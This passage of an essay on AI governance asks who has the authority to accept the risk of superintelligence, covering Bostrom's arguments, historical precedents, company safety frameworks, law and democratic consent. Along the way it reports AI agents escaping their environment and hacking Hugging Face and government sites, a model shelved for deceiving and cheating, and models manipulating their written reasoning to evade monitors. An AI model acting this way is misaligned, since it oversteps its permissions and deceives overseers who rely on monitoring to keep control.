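A developer can't easily combine this plan with the competition argument. The plan requires someone to hold back a finished system for perhaps a year or more, but according to the competition argument, rivals would use that time to overtake them. Anyone who relies on both has to explain what would stop rivals from doing so.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading summarises Bostrom's argument and may not be Clark's own view. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he warned that he had left out important factors. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but said it might never get done.

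Häggström finds that omission hard to excuse, especially because much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who could live in the future. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for the question he chose to answer first, since a disaster might leave no time to answer the second. He also thinks that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, a developer who launched superintelligence for their benefit would be overruling them.

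Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the average share of humanity that dies at launch, which raises another objection. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be justified if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years per person, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Few people would accept that, and contractualists would say that those who died had been sacrificed for the rest.

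People alive today would also disagree about the best launch date. If the risk is 10% and halves every year, then under Bostrom's formula an immediate launch is best for a person with nine years left to live, while a wait of just over two years is best for a person with 60 years left. He acknowledges such conflicts and argues that prioritising people who are worse off would usually favour an earlier date.

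The case for speed would weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then make sense, because it would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Developers who worry about the deaths that delay would cause therefore have a reason to work on medical AI first.

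### What an estimate of 10% commits anyone to

Developers can also argue that a figure like 10% mostly expresses ignorance and may fall as they learn more. In January 2026, for example, David Dalrymple, a prominent researcher and programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that his new estimate assumed no further progress on alignment, but argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

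However, a developer can't expect its own risk estimate to fall. If it were sure that next year's estimate would be 5%, its estimate should already be 5%. Suppose that tests have a 75% chance of lowering the estimate from 10% to 2% and a 25% chance of raising it to 34%, which average out to 10%. Leaving aside what its rivals do, the developer runs a 1.5% risk overall if it would stop after bad results, and the full 10% if it would continue regardless. Bostrom makes the same point about his own model, in which the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers let the results change their plans.

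There is some evidence that a later stop is possible. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026), and Pachocki promises that the company will hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Governments can also force a stop. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to make Anthropic take two models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web.

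However, The Next Web also reports that in February Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. OpenAI paused only partially, and by late August it had started training a more powerful model. If a company can't stop now because its rivals would continue, it will probably face the same rivals at the last step, with more money at stake.

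Clear evidence of danger might change that by persuading everyone at once, but developers may not get it in time. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. There may also be no distinct last step. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company having to approve a final deployment.

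Developers and their critics also disagree about what to do while the evidence is unclear. Amodei wants governments to intervene as narrowly as possible, partly because people who doubt the risks may turn out to be right. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the AI industry reverses the burden of proof by demanding definitive evidence of disaster before it changes course. An estimated 10% chance of disaster would fall far short of that standard.

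### Whether companies should decide alone

Coxon objected that private companies should not make this decision alone, and the argument that delay is harmful doesn't address his objection. Even if Bostrom's calculation were correct, it would show only that launching was a good choice, not that a company should make that choice alone. The chance to stop later doesn't address the objection either, because the people who decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" OpenAI's systems work for OpenAI.

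The competition argument is more relevant to whether a company has the right to decide for everyone. If the company really lowers everyone's risk from 24% to 23%, other people have less reason to complain that it endangers them. A passer-by who grabs the wheel of a runaway bus doesn't need the passengers' permission. Judge Brown likewise accepted that a surgeon might operate without consent in an emergency.

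But that excuse is weaker for someone who helped start the bus rolling, or who had time to ask for agreement. The heads of the leading companies publicly warned of extinction in May 2023, so they have had more than three years to seek the public's agreement. Even if each company lowers the risk slightly by joining, the companies together raise it from 5% to 23%. People can object to what the companies do jointly even if no single company could have prevented it.

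Anthropic had not issued a corporate response when The Next Web reported Coxon's resignation. Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best, but that doesn't explain why the company should be the one to decide. The companies come closer to an answer when they ask for outside limits. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and Pachocki writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". Both seem to accept that the decision shouldn't belong to companies alone, but neither promises to wait until somebody else can make it.

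## Who sets the acceptable level of risk, in past cases and now

Like the heads of AI companies today, some scientists in the past decided whether a project was safe enough for everybody else. Physicists did so before the first atomic bomb test and again before they switched on large particle colliders. Biologists tried to do the same for genetic engineering, until a city council intervened.

### The first atomic bomb test

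In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe then calculated that the air would lose heat faster than fusion could supply it.

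Two accounts describe the test Compton applied. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that nobody should make the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. Three years later the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

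Buck's story is doubtful. Bethe later insisted that ignition had been impossible. If so, Compton had no probability to compare with a limit. The main technical report, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, compares the heat gained with the heat lost and gives no probability. It dates from August 1946, a year after the test, so its call for further work could not have affected the test.

If Compton did set that limit and Hubinger's estimate is right, the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade is more than 30,000 times the risk Compton would have allowed.

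General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, and Oppenheimer went ahead with the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the fear of a German bomb no longer applied. Because the project was secret, only insiders could have objected. Groves and Oppenheimer were right that the test would not ignite the atmosphere, but bomb designers sometimes got such calculations wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

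### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) acted much more openly. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that might create new infectious bacteria. About 150 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

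The participants sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each class to a level of containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They thought some experiments too dangerous to do, but they set no limit on the probability of an outbreak. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976.

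That summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and asked for a three-month halt to such work and later extended it. The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides.

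In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law the next month. The residents had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but they also argued that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves, and that research should not expose the public to risks that informed citizens were unwilling to accept. The council could have banned the research, and Harvard would have had to comply within the city.

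The feared outbreaks never happened, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The delay did little harm, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until it consumed the Earth. John Marburger, the laboratory's director, asked four physicists to investigate. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider.

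The four physicists found strong theoretical reasons to rule out a disaster. They also pointed to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of collisions with high-energy particles from space. A separate group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used similar evidence to calculate that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 50 million. The collider opened in 2000 and ran for a quarter of a century without causing a disaster.

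In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that commentators had called upper limits on the risk of catastrophe reassuring without justifying why they were low enough. With six billion people alive, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve an ordinary physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, based on the astronomical evidence alone, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. These were upper limits, so the true risk could have been zero, and the Brookhaven group relied mainly on theory.

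He proposed that people agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate. A limit that scientists choose after seeing the risk estimate is hard to trust, because they can choose one that their project passes.

Very low estimates are also weak because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument may be far larger than the calculated risk, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A mistake would remove the reason for believing that the risk is one in 50 million, though it wouldn't mean that a disaster will follow.

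Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, five physicists wrote a new safety report and the laboratory's scientific advisers reviewed it. As at Brookhaven, the laboratory building the machine chose the people who judged its safety. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg, but neither court ruled on the physics. The judge in Hawaii found that she had no jurisdiction, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order.

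### How AI companies set the level

Frontier developers publish more about their procedures than the Manhattan Project could. They define dangerous abilities, then test whether a model has them. If it does, they add safeguards, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to proceed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four danger thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage work in ways that make a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth is the automation of research. Anthropic would consider it reached if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

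For each threshold, Anthropic describes what the whole industry should be able to show. For example, when a model can give serious help to amateur weapon-makers, its developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not put a number on "strong" or "significantly", and it says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

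Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei therefore helps judge the value of success as well as the chance of failure, although many people doubt that AI will benefit them at all.

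Anthropic's earlier policies had a stricter test. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research institute GovAI, the first version set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since dropping that promise in February, Anthropic has committed to delaying only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures. If it is competing closely with a developer that lacks such measures, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

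However, more people must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In that case, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Although Anthropic created the trust, requiring the trust's approval is a real check on this argument.

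OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

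Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". The safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and an internal body reviews it before release. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

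| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025; OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Test for going ahead | Whether benefits justify the remaining risk | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the safety case is adequate |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |
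| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | None given | None given | None given |

The numbers in these documents measure abilities, costs or the size of a harm. None of the three companies says how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the company to stop. Amodei said in an interview that 25% was too high, but his company's policy sets no maximum probability. The companies meet part of Kent's demand by publishing their danger thresholds before they test each new model. They don't meet the rest, because they choose how much risk is acceptable and their own employees judge whether a model exceeds it.

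A good reason to avoid a numerical limit is that nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 5% one, so a company could meet almost any limit by adjusting its estimate. It is easier to test whether an AI system has a specific dangerous ability. But without even a rough numerical limit, an executive who calls a risk acceptable could mean 0.1% or 10%, and the public couldn't tell which.

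### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In 2026 OpenAI showed that it will not accept some risks. After its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, the company stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Then, for two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

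A second reason was that OpenAI had evidence that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing development at that point (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI kept at least part of that commitment, which required noticeably more computing power. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. But just as a model might have reached the limit, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework that set it.

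OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The rating delayed the model's release by weeks while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the company released it later that month.

The second pause became public in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company later said that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

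On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it was withholding a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that Jain described high levels of deception and a failure to check back for further directions. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

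It is unclear who made these decisions. OpenAI's August announcement names nobody. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the first pause to reporters, and Jain explained the shelved release after researchers had raised concerns, but this doesn't show that either of them made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership decides on safeguards. Lower-ranking staff can stop individual jobs. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

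OpenAI has since tried to turn these responses into a routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved the model, says developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, divides precautions into three stages (research, use by staff and public release) and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

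These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will give up time and money when a model visibly misbehaves, but much weaker evidence of how much extinction risk it would accept. Each stop followed a break-in or a poor test result that would have embarrassed any company, and each lasted weeks or affected one product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also launched three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. A company willing to accept a 10% risk of extinction might have made the same choices as one willing to accept only 0.1%.

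Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That could be true, but Anthropic was again judging its own models.

### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, explain how they decide what is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable.

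The code therefore lets a company proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself. Its risk levels must refer to what models can do. Companies may add estimates of probability, but the code doesn't require this or set a maximum. Companies must justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office, which can question a weak justification.

The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it can't directly stop a company from training a model in the United States.

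California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report certain catastrophic dangers.

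California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. Anthropic deliberately uses the term more narrowly in its own policy, for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. The law does not allow the state to block a model for being too dangerous. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a company that might soon be worth $2 trillion.

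OpenAI responded to both laws in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The laws have thus made companies explain and follow their own standards, but have not replaced those standards with a public one.

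### What outsiders can read and what they can stop

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed, and at least 200 of its employees can read the full text. It must bring in an outside reviewer if the trust asks for a review, or if its models cross the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are allowed to publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects them with the trust's approval, they can't block a model, and their 30 days to comment might end after the decision.

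The public has even less power. People in Europe and California can read what companies disclose, complain to officials and vote for stricter laws, but they can't hold up the work as the Cambridge council did while residents questioned the scientists. A city could refuse a laboratory because the danger seemed to come from that building, but an AI company that lost a permit in one city could train the same model elsewhere.

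National governments can do more, as the White House showed in June when it made Anthropic take two models offline. The public had no formal part in that decision. Donald Trump has shown little interest in using national security powers to slow the industry. In September, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

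## What would give anyone the authority to accept the risk for everyone

Trump has a better claim than any AI company's chief executive to decide what risks the United States should run, because Americans elected him. But Americans are only about 4% of the people human extinction would kill.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers experts who claim power because of their knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question would apply to developers who argue that the people who understand AI best should decide. Even if a developer knows the odds better than other people, it still needs a further reason why it may accept the risk on their behalf.

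### Consent, votes and reasons

Everyone's informed consent would give developers the authority to accept the risk, because people who knew the odds and agreed to the danger could hardly complain that a company had no right to expose them to it. Developers can't get that consent, because about a quarter of the people alive are under 15, too young to give it, and a single adult's refusal would be enough to stop the project.

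Elected governments often accept risks for citizens who never agreed to them, for example by licensing a nuclear power station. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic decisions bind even the citizens who oppose them, because everyone had an equal say and people who ignore the result put their own judgement above everyone else's. He also thinks a majority can't use this authority to take away other people's basic rights. So even within one country, a majority probably couldn't legitimately vote to give a minority a 10% chance of dying.

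Another view is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, wherever they live. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. He avoids the problem by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means almost everyone in the world. That looks absurd for a town's parking rules but is much more plausible for a technology that might kill everybody, since everyone would count as affected even under a narrow definition. The principle doesn't settle how they should decide, because giving each person either a vote or a veto would satisfy it.

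John Rawls thought a decision's authority depends on the reasons behind it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Many philosophers apply a similar test to particular laws. A law can pass even if some people disagree with it, but they must be able to accept the kind of reason the government gives for it.

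Some reasons for building superintelligence would not justify imposing the risk on everyone. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens gives nobody else a reason to run the risk, and Aaronson's hope of answering humanity's greatest questions would persuade only some people. Almost anyone could accept preventing disease, or some other threat to human survival, as a reason. But people who accept those reasons can still disagree about whether they justify a risk of 0.1% or 10%, so they would still need a vote or another fair way to decide.

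### Whether developers already have permission

Developers can argue that they already have the authority they need. In a free society people may do what the law doesn't forbid. Scientists don't hold a referendum before each experiment, and nobody held a vote on railways or the internet. The heads of the leading companies warned publicly of extinction in 2023, so governments have had years to stop them. The Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump went further when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Developers can also point to the more than a billion people who use AI products, many of them every day.

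The argument that people consent to AI's risks by using it resembles John Locke's claim in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he would drown if he left. Chatbot users have even less choice than Hume's passenger, because cancelling a subscription doesn't end their exposure to a catastrophe.

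Silence is sometimes consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons describes a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. The members consent by saying nothing, because they know what he is asking and can easily object without suffering for it. Nobody asks people who use AI for help with a spreadsheet whether they object to a 10% risk of extinction. Their use of AI is good evidence that they value it, which helps to justify building it, but they haven't agreed to the danger. Billions of people don't use AI at all and would die in the same catastrophe.

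The freedom to do research doesn't usually include the freedom to endanger strangers. Drunk drivers wronged the people they put at risk even before drunk driving was illegal, so a developer can have no right to impose a risk on others even if it breaks no law.

Politicians' inaction is also weak evidence that they approve of the risk. Many of them may not have known how high the estimates were until September 2026, when, according to Axios, millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. Others, like Bessent, felt unable to act because of China, but that doesn't mean they found the danger acceptable. Axios also reported that AI executives were urging governments to impose restraint, so the executives don't seem to regard the lack of it as a considered decision.

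Trump's encouragement is harder to dismiss, because he has heard the warnings and still wants to win the AI race. But he has never said how much risk he would accept to win, and Congress has never voted on the question. Encouraging developers to move quickly doesn't mean agreeing to whatever chance of catastrophe that involves.

### Problems with asking the public

Letting the public decide would also create difficulties. Voters might reject a system that would have saved hundreds of millions of lives, or approve a deadly one after a clever advertising campaign. Their answers can also depend on how the question is asked, as the polls on a ban showed. Voters would not lose the right to decide merely by making mistakes, just as a patient has the right to refuse an operation that would have helped her. But to get a meaningful answer, a government would have to offer them realistic alternatives.

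Voters sometimes decide about AI directly. In November 2026, Americans passed 46 of 47 measures restricting the development of data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Those votes gave communities power over what companies build near them, but voters were not deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction.

A majority could also endanger a minority. Older people who hoped for new cures might outvote younger people who would rather wait for safer AI. Unlike a majority that sends other people to do its dangerous work, this one would face the same catastrophe as the minority, so it would have good reason to take the risk seriously. But it might still receive far more of the benefits.

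No country can consent for the rest of the world, but refusing a risk takes less authority than imposing one. If Congress banned superintelligence, foreigners might lose cures they had hoped for, but the ban would not put them in any new danger. Approving a project with a 10% chance of causing extinction would endanger more than seven billion people who cannot vote in American elections.

Future people can't vote. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who presses public bodies to think about the long term. An official like this could argue for future people's interests at a hearing on AI, but couldn't consent to the risk on their behalf.

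Requiring unanimity would let one person block any project, but it would also let one developer block a ban, so it favours whatever would happen without an agreement. A more workable rule might require a large majority to accept a risk of extinction but only a simple majority to refuse it. Accepting the risk would take more votes because extinction is irreversible, whereas voters could reconsider a refusal the following year, although that would be too late for people who had died in the meantime.

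### Licences, assemblies and insurance

A legislature could set a maximum probability of catastrophe and forbid a regulator to license any project that exceeds it. Dutch law generally forbids building homes near a dangerous industrial site where a permanent resident would have more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an accident at the site. Engineers can base such estimates partly on records of past leaks and explosions, but an AI regulator would have to rely much more on judgement. The advantage of a legal limit is that elected politicians would have to defend a number in public.

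A citizens' assembly could help decide how much AI risk to accept. In 2016 Ireland brought together 99 randomly selected citizens to study its constitutional ban on abortion. After hearing from experts and campaigners, they recommended changing it, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum by about two to one. An assembly on AI would give its members time to learn about a subject that many poll respondents say they don't understand.

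Organisers could also draw an assembly from the whole world. A representative group of 100 would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. But a group that small could misrepresent world opinion by chance. If humanity were evenly divided, 55 or more of the 100 would favour going ahead nearly one time in five. No worldwide referendum could confirm the assembly's decision, so governments would have to decide how much weight to give it.

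Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. A law could also make developers buy insurance, so that insurers would examine their safety measures and charge reckless companies more. This could work well for cyberattacks or accidents in hospitals, but it would fail for extinction, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a risk that would leave nobody to make a claim.

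The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have become an uninsurable disaster, to account for the larger danger. Companies would then pay for some of the extinction risk in advance, since no one could collect damages after an extinction. But liability would not give people a chance to refuse the risk.

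### Senator Sanders's proposed ban

The most prominent American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines licensing with a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

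Developers would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing the system. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

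The summary gives no maximum probability of catastrophe, so the department would have to decide whether to set one. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department would also decide which systems count as "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology improved. Congress often leaves such details to officials, but here an unelected official would make much of the decision about acceptable risk.

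The ban might also cover more than its name suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models already have. On that reading, the bill would outlaw current frontier models, although Casar says it would not pause all AI systems. Voters can't properly authorise a ban if they misunderstand what it covers. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

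Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders declared the emergency in a speech on 2 December, but only the president can do so formally. He admitted that experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", so he was arguing from caution as well as from a belief about the odds.

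He plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. More moderate Democrats may not support the bill, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

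### A treaty and a call for public support

The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and want a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

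Their treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. Nobody could train another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing AI. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous.

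Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want every country to pause, with sanctions against those that refuse and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that governs the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the council can respond quickly. But the two governments rule only a little over a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out. The governments have a strong claim to stop their own companies, and perhaps to stop foreign projects that threaten their citizens' lives. They would have a much weaker claim to end the halt, because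 if they relaxed the limits while a serious risk remained, they would be accepting that risk for everyone else.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories.

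*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call, describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description leaves out the call's second condition, public acceptance. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people didn't want machines to replace them.

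The one-sentence Statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be or whose support counts. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that no developer had asked humanity whether building such systems was acceptable. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said, but the poll published with the Statement covered only Americans. Governments could make the condition more precise, for instance by requiring two-thirds majorities in referendums across countries that contain most of the world's people.

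| Route | Whose views count | What they decide | How they can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
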